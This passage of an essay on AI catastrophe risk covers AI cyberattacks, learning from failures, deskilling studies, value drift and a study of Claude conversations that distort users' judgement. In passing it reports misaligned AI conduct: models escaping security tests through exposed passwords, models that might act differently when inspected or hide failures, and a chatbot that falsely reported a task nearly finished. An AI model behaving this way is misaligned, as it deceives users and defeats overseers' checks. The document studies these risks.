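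The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

OpenAI had already tried something close to what Toner recommends. In the summer, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI delayed the release and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

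Defenders have made some use of the time. At the start of November, software makers were fixing flaws at a record pace, with more than a thousand fixes to the core of the Linux operating system in one month, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The British government had also used AI to find hundreds of potential weaknesses in its own systems.

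Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organisations can't yet rely on automated defences (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

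This evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan on which measures would work, but it is less encouraging about whether people will take them. AI can find a flaw and help write the fix, but someone at the hospital still has to install it. Most cyberattacks are visible and survivable, and they happen often enough for organisations to learn from them. The main doubt is whether organisations can act on those lessons within a few months.

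### A failure with no second try

If an AI system took control from people, they could not apply what they had learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get AI right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it goes wrong. Toner grants that her proposal deals with misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from machines more capable than they are, because nobody has experience with that problem.

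Bernardi and colleagues' framework has the same limit. They also consider a case in which institutions hand so many important decisions to AI that people can no longer oversee them. As one remedy, they suggest that governments remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities break up companies. That only works if governments still have the power to do it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage could be permanent if a problem goes unchecked even briefly.

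Learning by trial and error is dangerous even if only a small share of failures are unrecoverable. Suppose a society needs 20 serious failures to learn how to handle a technology, and 1% of such failures are unrecoverable. Its chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If 10% are unrecoverable, the chance falls to about 12%.

One reply is that people can learn from smaller failures, as they have with nuclear weapons. AI has already produced some. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords. Developers can study what went wrong and add better barriers. But some AI models, unlike a cracked aircraft wing, could behave differently when inspected, so a correction may only seem to have worked.

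Calculation can sometimes replace experience. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. But nine years later, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in part of the fuel. Physicists understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone yet understands how a large AI model produces its outputs.

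The objection is persuasive only if a single failure could go that far. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, because they expect people to give AI systems power gradually and only after good behaviour, which would limit the first serious failures. If they are wrong, restrictions are much easier to justify as a defence against takeover than against misuse, because governments could realistically limit who trains the most advanced models.

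### Whether survivors can trust a good record

The claim that no earlier technology has caused an existential catastrophe (P1) has a selection problem, because if one had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it. Similarly, medieval builders look more skilful than they were because the cathedrals people visit today are mostly the ones that stayed up.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people can underestimate the risk of extinction because only survivors can look back at past catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 planets have inhabitants like us. Each planet has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving it. On average, 500 planets escape, and 50 of the other 500 have survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their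 past, while the true risk of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

The bias grows as a catastrophe gets deadlier. If nobody could survive one, every surviving population would find no catastrophe in its past, however dangerous its planet was. If 90% of the populations that had a catastrophe survived it, 450 of the 950 surviving populations would find one in their past. That is 47%, close to the true risk of 50%.

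Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards that people estimate from traces on Earth, such as impact craters. Independent evidence can reduce the bias in those estimates. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that avoids the bias, but the limit applies only to dangers that don't depend on human activity, which excludes AI.

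Other writers reject the argument. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that our inability to observe some catastrophes biases estimates from the historical record. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the argument, but is labeled "Extremely uncertain".

The critics could defend their conclusion by counting survival as evidence. Suppose a world is equally likely to be safe, with a 10% chance of extinction each century, or dangerous, with a 50% chance. Its people have a 90% chance of surviving a century if the world is safe and a 50% chance if it is dangerous. If they survive, the probability that their world is safe rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

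A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that, in a universe with enough planets, there would be survivors somewhere whether the risk of catastrophe was high or low, and they would all find that they had survived. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story makes this reply less convincing. A prisoner who is still alive after 50 marksmen have fired has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death.

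This disagreement may not matter much for the argument about AI. Even without any bias, a short record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would still have been about 44%. The shadow would also make little difference here, since many people would probably survive a nuclear war. Nor would it hide a permanent loss of control that left people alive, because they could look back on it. So the fact that no earlier technology caused such a loss is real evidence about those technologies, but none of them could make its own plans or decisions.

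Near misses are useful for judging a risk because people survive to report them. We can learn something about the danger of nuclear war from the false alarm of 1983 that we can't learn from the peaceful years around it. It is therefore important that AI companies report their near misses, including those that did no damage.

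## Dependence on AI and the loss of skills

People can learn from an AI system's failures only if someone notices them, and noticing them can require the skill that the system has replaced. A radiologist who has stopped reading scans may miss the software's errors. The premise that adapting to AI weakens skills (H3) long rested mostly on surveys and guesswork, but researchers have now tested it on doctors, programmers and students. Some got worse at working without AI, and others didn't.

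### The withdrawal test

Suppose a technology stopped working tomorrow. People would lose whatever advantage it had given them, which might only put them back where they started. If they had also lost the ability to do the job the old way, they would be worse off than before they adopted it. The two losses add up:

loss on withdrawal = gain from the technology + loss of the earlier ability

Suppose an accountant completes 10 tax returns a day by hand and 30 with software. Ten years later the software fails, and she completes only 6 by hand. Her output has fallen by 24 returns a day, 20 because she no longer has the software and 4 because she has lost skill.

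She can probably regain those 4 with practice. Doing so would be much harder if her firm had also thrown out its paper forms and the tax office no longer accepted them. Dependence therefore gets more serious as people go from losing a convenience, to losing a personal skill, to losing the institutions that could do the work without the technology.

| Technology | Convenience | Personal skill | Institutions |
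|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Faster sums | Mental arithmetic gets rusty | Schools still teach arithmetic |
| Satellite navigation | Directions on demand | Memory for routes may weaken | Some services have no good substitute for the signals |
| Autopilots | Less work on long flights | Pilots lose track of the flight more easily | Airlines still employ and test pilots |
| Hospital software | Instant records | Newer staff may never have used paper charts | Hospitals can use paper for a while, but treat fewer patients |

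*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies and found that using calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills. Pupils who use a calculator still have to work out which calculation to do.

Satellite navigation may do more damage. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) found that spatial memory declined more over three years in drivers who had used GPS more, though only 13 drivers were retested. Most drivers could still manage with a map, but ports and emergency services also use satellite signals, and the consultancy London Economics estimated in 2017 that losing them for five days would cost the United Kingdom £5.2 billion.

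*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and spotting failed instruments. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. The US aviation regulator later urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

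In May 2021, Ireland's health service suddenly had to work without its computers after criminals disabled them. Staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and restoring all the servers took about four months. Staff still knew how to treat patients, but they could not quickly find out who was due for which treatment.

Even ordinary office software can erode skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

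### Doctors who use AI on some days

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

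Before the clinics introduced AI, their doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, or 60 fewer per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). With AI, the rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be chance. Taken at face value, switching the AI off would lower these clinics' detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, and the doctors' loss of skill would account for the whole drop.

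There are good reasons to interpret the figures cautiously. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics took more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of roughly equal length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical corrections missed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

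A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they had stopped. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
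|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and the inexperienced doctors were gaining ordinary experience over the same two years or so, which could have hidden such a loss.

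Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. In that case the doctors had stopped paying full attention, which is a problem if the software fails but is much easier to reverse than a lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

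### Programmers and students who are still learning

Beginners may be at greater risk, since they could fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a large difference (0.74 standard deviations). The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors.

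The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| What the programmers did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Let AI do everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
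| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

About 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each of these averages comes from a handful of programmers. They also chose how to work, so those who scored 86% may have done well because they were the keenest to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped almost twice as many.

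In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used a pretest without AI instead. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant overall. The 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

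The experiment is better evidence that AI can displace practice than that it destroys what people already know. People can't have forgotten fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. The control group had had more practice, and some of the AI users may have been annoyed to lose their assistant.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested a remedy on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial covered four 90-minute lessons in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a guarded version that used teachers' input to give hints without giving the answer, and some with only books and notes. An early version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot improved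 scores during practice by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. The guarded version largely removed this harm, but its 127% gain during practice did not lead to a similar gain in learning.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from whether AI replaces practice or adds to it, a distinction that *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes in a study of competitive programmers. The quality of work done with AI doesn't reliably show which has happened, because two programmers can hand in equally good work when only one of them has learned anything. Yao looked for signs of AI use in programmers' online practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among recent entrants who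 reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better there. But programmers who had let AI do their practice for them would mostly have failed to qualify, so they are mostly missing from the comparison.

This would explain why hints did less harm than answers in Turkey, and why calculators did little harm in schools. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because in most of these studies, with the main exception of the Turkish trial, people chose how to use AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found that none of course length, task type or AI model significantly explained why results varied.

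The studies also measure different things. AI could have different effects on a pupil's score while she uses it, the day after she loses it and a year later, and almost nobody has measured the last of these. The AI has also changed since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that often needed supervision even on small tasks. A current model would leave a beginner with far less to do and therefore less to learn from.

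### When nobody learns the job

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members loses it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software. If AI does the simple work that used to go to junior programmers, companies will hire fewer of them, and those they hire will learn less. Fewer people will then become senior programmers who can check what AI has written.

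The loss of skills could take years to notice. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior engineers, 40 retire each year, and it takes eight years to train a replacement. If companies stop hiring trainees today, those already in training will keep the number at 1,000 for eight years, and the decision will seem only to save money. After that, the number will fall by 40 a year. If companies notice when it reaches 800 and immediately start hiring trainees again, it will still fall to 480 before the first of them qualify.

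The companies could avoid this by training more people than they need, but each would prefer its competitors to pay for the training. Airlines can't leave training to their competitors, because regulators require pilots to train and pass regular tests. Few other professions adopting AI have a similar rule about working without AI.

### What people get in return

People have worried about losing skills to technology since at least the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. The king was partly right, since hardly anyone today could recite an epic poem. But people who no longer had to memorise everything could compare documents, keep accounts and build on the work of long-dead strangers.

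Högberg goes further and argues that the human mind has never worked alone. A blind person who explores a path with a stick feels the ground at its tip, as if the stick were part of the hand. On this view, an AI assistant could become one more part of how people think, and testing them without it would be like testing the blind person without the stick.

Dependence on a tool is not always bad. By the withdrawal test, modern societies depend on writing more than on almost anything else, and nobody wants to give it up. But an AI model can make decisions for its users, whereas readers still have to decide what to make of a written page. A company can also switch off an AI model or change how it works overnight, which no company can do to writing. And dependence is worthwhile only if people can use the effort it saves for something else. The programmers who used AI to learn a new library saved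 no significant time on average, so they lost some understanding and gained very little.

People who use AI every day often feel the trade is worth it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt more able to shape their own lives. One had learned enough about autism services to question his son's clinicians, and another used the time she saved to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

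These gains mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes did. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to do the work herself, but she kept using it. Another user, who noticed himself turning to a chatbot for a simple sum, worried about "getting dumb" but had no plans to stop either.

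The study measured how capable people felt, and people can feel more capable while their unaided skills decline. It also recruited only daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried AI and given it up. Most of the team worked for Google or a consultancy, though they report the users' fears at length. The findings still challenge the premise that people will respond well to AI's problems (P4), because users saw a tool fail badly and changed almost nothing. Users with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. They used AI for the widest range of needs, including emotional support, and would presumably lose the most if it went away.

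### When lost skill could matter for catastrophe

The loss of a skill is relevant to AI catastrophe when people need that skill to check, correct or replace an AI system. If every driver forgot how to read a map, many would get lost, but humanity would not be in danger.

As AI improves, human checking matters less for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 serious errors a year and skilled reviewers catch 90% of them, so 100 get through. If the reviewers' skills decline until they catch only 60%, 400 get through. But if the AI also improves and makes only 200 errors, 80 get through, which is fewer than at the start. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre makes a similar point about colonoscopy, saying some people would ask why doctors' skill matters if the AI finds more cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that across 44 trials, doctors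 found adenomas in an average of 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

The same expert adds that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and limited in size. If every hospital uses the same model, one fault can affect all of them on the same day. A model that hid its failures would also be most dangerous where its reviewers were weakest. A second AI system could do some of the checking, but it would add little protection if it missed the same errors as the first.

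The skills that matter most for preventing a sudden AI takeover are those of the few thousand people who build and test the most advanced models. If they rely on AI both to write their code and to judge whether it is safe, they may miss a serious problem in the next model. Whether the public keeps basic skills such as arithmetic makes little difference to this danger. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers partly because supervising AI gets harder as models improve, and harder still if the supervisors' own skills decline.

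Reversing a gradual loss of influence would take much broader skills, because people would have to run banks, courts and power grids some other way. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people would also need institutions that can change the arrangement. A town of capable bookkeepers can't leave an AI bank if there is no other bank to join. People can also lose their place in institutions while their skills remain good.

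### Evolutionary traps

Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for a situation in which animals prefer something that harms them, usually because people have changed their surroundings. Insects fly at electric lights, and seabirds eat floating plastic because they can't tell it from food. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, apply the idea to whole societies. To count as a trap, a development has to meet three criteria:

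1. It began as a useful adaptation.
2. It is harming human well-being worldwide, or researchers have suggested that it will.
3. It has some mechanism that makes the harm harder to escape once the mechanism has started.

A trap develops in four phases. First a new practice begins, and then it spreads around the world. In the third phase, signs of harm appear, but distance or delay hides them from the people who could respond. In the fourth, the trapping mechanism makes it very hard to change course. The paper's example is antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics saved lives, so people used them everywhere, and resistant bacteria spread until doctors needed new drugs just to keep up.

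The researchers identified 14 traps and judged how far each had developed:

| Group | Traps and their phases |
|---|---|
| Global | Oversimplified production (4), growth for its own sake (4), overshooting environmental limits (4), international division (3–4), contagion such as pandemics (4) |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in (3–4), chemical pollution (4), existential technology such as nuclear weapons (4), technological autonomy (2–3), misinformation (3–4) |
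| Structural | Short-termism (4), overconsumption (4), loss of contact with nature (3–4), loss of local social ties (2–3) |

"Technological autonomy" is the danger that people come to rely on automation that does not serve their needs. The researchers placed it in phase 2 because investment in AI and robots was growing and new kinds were appearing. They added phase 3 because signs of coming failures might already exist but be hard to see. They did not think the trapping mechanism had started. The engineers in the invented example would be in phase 3 during the eight years when their number held steady.

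This is a set of judgements by a small group of experts. Staff at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which studies sustainability, suggested the forces at work, and ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps. Three authors did most of the scoring, and colleagues helped settle disputes. The authors call the result a first step and invite others to challenge it. Such judgements can combine knowledge from fields whose researchers rarely work together and identify what to watch, but they can't give the probability that AI will become a trap. The group was also looking for traps, so it did not count developments that looked like traps but turned out well. And it met between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry had used a chatbot like today's.

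They propose permanence as the mechanism for technological autonomy, meaning that a technology rarely disappears once people have invented it. That is true, but people can still stop using it. Drivers have stopped using leaded petrol even though chemists still know how to make it. People could stop using AI in the same way without forgetting how to build it, provided they still had an alternative.

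### Dependence that cannot be undone

Some living things have gone past that point. Aphids feed on plant sap, which lacks several of the amino acids they need, and a bacterium called *Buchnera* that lives inside their cells supplies them. They have lived together for well over 100 million years. Shigenobu and colleagues (2000) sequenced the bacterium's genome and found only 583 genes for making proteins, while *E. coli*, a relative that can live on its own, has more than 4,000. *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes it would need to build its own outer surface, and it can't survive outside the aphid.

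*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, gradually lost the ability to live alone. The bacterium is unharmed when a mutation breaks a gene for something the aphid already supplies, so natural selection does not remove the mutation. Later mutations delete what remains of the gene. Free-living bacteria can sometimes pick up a working copy from a neighbour, but *Buchnera* passes from mother to offspring and hardly ever meets other bacteria. To live alone again, it would need hundreds of genes back, and regaining only one or two would not help.

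The aphids are in a slightly better position, because some species have replaced *Buchnera* with a yeast-like fungus that does a similar job. But they still can't live without a symbiont. Similarly, a company that can switch between three AI suppliers can leave a bad one, but it still needs AI.

The comparison with people is limited because people can preserve a skill they no longer practise, whereas no copy of a gene remains in *Buchnera*'s lineage once it is lost. People can keep books, recordings and teachers, and their children are born as able to learn the skill as earlier generations were. Skills that have gone unused for a generation can come back within a few years.

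Records alone may not be enough, though. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for nuclear warheads, and then closed the plant. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the country needed more in the 2000s, few records existed and almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The old workers had not known it was essential. Solving the problem cost $69 million and delayed the warhead programme by at least a year. The government could wait because it still had working warheads. A country that had to relearn how to run its hospitals and power grids without AI would need them to keep working while it learned.

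## How adaptation changes what people value

People relearn a lost skill only if they still want it. The US government rebuilt its Fogbank plant because it still wanted warheads. A government that no longer cared whether people could run hospitals without AI would have no reason to make a similar effort. The premise that adapting to AI wears away skills and influence (H3) therefore includes the claim that living with AI will change what people care about, perhaps including whether they care about staying in charge.

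### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change in what people value that they did not choose and would not have endorsed if they had reflected on it beforehand. Suppose Anna votes in every local election, and ten years later she no longer cares about voting. Whether her values have drifted depends on how that change came about.

If she learned that the council had lost its powers, she has changed a belief. She may care about self-government as much as ever but know that this vote decides nothing. If a party that expected to lose sent her messages designed to make her cynical, it manipulated her. Manipulation can cause value drift, but drift can also happen without it. Perhaps an AI assistant dealt with the council for her, the potholes got filled, and she gradually stopped thinking of the town's affairs as her own.

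Values can also change for the better. Suppose Anna once looked down on immigrants and stopped after getting to know some who lived nearby. Most people, including Anna, would call that moral progress. But her own approval doesn't prove much, because people whose values have changed for the worse also judge the change by the values they have now.

A better test is whether she would have endorsed the change beforehand if she had known the facts and had time to think. This test is hard to apply, since a slave owner in 1800 might have rejected abolition however long he thought about it. His rejection counts for less if it rested on false beliefs about the people he enslaved or on the money he made from their labor.

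We can also ask whether reasons caused the change. One way to check is to imagine the same source arguing for the opposite view. If Anna would have accepted whatever her assistant told her, its reasons had little effect on her change of mind, even if they happened to be good. Finally, it matters whether people can undo the change. Drift that they can reverse may still be regrettable, but it is much less dangerous.

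### Wanting only what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what they can get, without realising it. He distinguished this from deliberately trying to want less, and from learning. Someone who moves to a city and grows to love it may have learned what cities offer. If she moves back to her village and at once prefers village life again, her preferences probably just followed her circumstances.

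The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of how well people live. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen did not believe they were healthier than widowers. They had apparently come to expect so little that they no longer considered feeling unwell worth complaining about.

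The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that governments should look at what people are able to do, such as live in good health or take part in politics, and not only at whether they are satisfied.

Outsiders can misuse the idea, though. Serene Khader pointed out in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that poor women often know exactly what they lack and accept bad terms because nobody offers better ones. Many disabled people rate their lives about as highly as other people do, and non-disabled people who attribute this to adaptation may be wrong about what disability is like. Showing that a preference is adaptive takes some evidence that the person would want something else if she had more options, not just disapproval of what she wants now.

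AI could produce ordinary sour grapes. For example, a manager whose firm no longer needs her judgement may decide that she never liked making decisions. But AI could also change people's wants by making some things very easy to get. Someone with a chatbot that is available at any hour and always responds attentively may lose patience with friends who turn up late and disagree with him. Elster's account doesn't quite fit this case because the friends are still there, but the chatbot user might still have been dismayed if he had seen the change coming.

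### What the plough did to beliefs about women

Technology changed people's values long before AI. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped beliefs about whether women should work outside the home. A woman with a hoe could stop to look after a child. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and a firm grip, and is dangerous with small children nearby. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. So men did more of the farming, and people came to see the home as women's natural place.

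In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether such beliefs had outlived the plough. They used a database describing how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation. The database records whether 1,156 of these groups had ploughs, and only 159 did. The researchers matched the groups to 7,612 present-day languages and to population maps to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used ploughs. They then compared countries, allowing for income, climate, the quality of farmland, and how their people's ancestors had lived.

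| Outcome, 2000–2010 | Average country | Where everyone has plough ancestry, compared with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 51% | 12.4 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | 15.2 points lower |
| Women's share of seats in parliament | 12% | 4.8 points lower |

These figures compare the two extremes. Where plough ancestry was higher by a more typical amount (one standard deviation, or 47 percentage points), the share of women in the labour force was 5.9 points lower. The result for parliament appears only after the researchers allow for income, because plough countries tend to have higher incomes, and richer countries elect more women.

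Alesina and colleagues checked whether the plough was linked to less equal beliefs about women only because people who already wanted women to stay at home adopted it more readily. They used the soil and climate where each group had lived, which beliefs about women could not have changed. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, although people grind and eat them all in similar ways, so the grain that suited a group's land predicts whether it ploughed. The results of this method were consistent with the plough having affected beliefs. The researchers also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who had grown up under the same laws and in the same job markets as their neighbours. Those whose ancestors ploughed still held less equal beliefs, so families must have passed on some of the effect.

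Vu (2025) retested the result in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* and found that it held up. According to *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, a 2024 machine-learning reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi found an even larger effect on women's employment. However, Conley and Kelly (2024) warn in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that studies linking the distant past to the present can mistake accidents of geography for real effects, because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways. Vu allowed for this problem and still found the effect. The plough also can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used one.

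This looks a lot like value drift. Nobody adopted the plough to change what people thought of women, and the belief survived among people who had never ploughed a field. But the belief was not permanent. In the United States, where most people have plough ancestry, the share of women in the labour force rose from about 34% in 1950 to 60% in 2000. In a blog post on their study, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn caution against concluding that only history matters.

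A related study, *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today*, reports that descendants of plough societies have more men relative to women, and that the effect is larger among older people. This may be because the preference for sons has weakened over time, though the neglect of girls and women could also add up over a lifetime. So the plough supports the claim that people's values can change as they adapt to a technology (H3), but counts against the claim that people can't reverse those changes (H4).

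### What people ask Claude to decide

The first large study of how AI affects its users' judgement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), appeared in January 2026. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. One model screened out conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

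| Distortion | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality: the user may come to believe something false | Claude confirms that a user's colleagues are spying on her | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | Claude calls a user's partner "toxic", and he accepts this without question | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
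| Action: the user lets Claude make personal choices | A user sends someone she is dating whatever Claude writes, word for word | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The table counts conversations that *could* distort someone's judgement. A patient who takes whatever her doctor prescribes runs a similar risk, and usually comes to no harm. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, appearing in about 720 conversations (0.048%) for reality and 270 (0.018%) for action. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even low rates would affect many people if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

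The risk was greatest where people had the most at stake personally. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This offers limited reassurance, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have drifted generally don't think anything has gone wrong.

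Claude rarely had to pressure users, who asked it "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" and mostly accepted the answers. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

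The ratings matter because AI companies train their models partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test one of the programs that predict those preferences during training. The program did little to encourage or discourage the risky answers.

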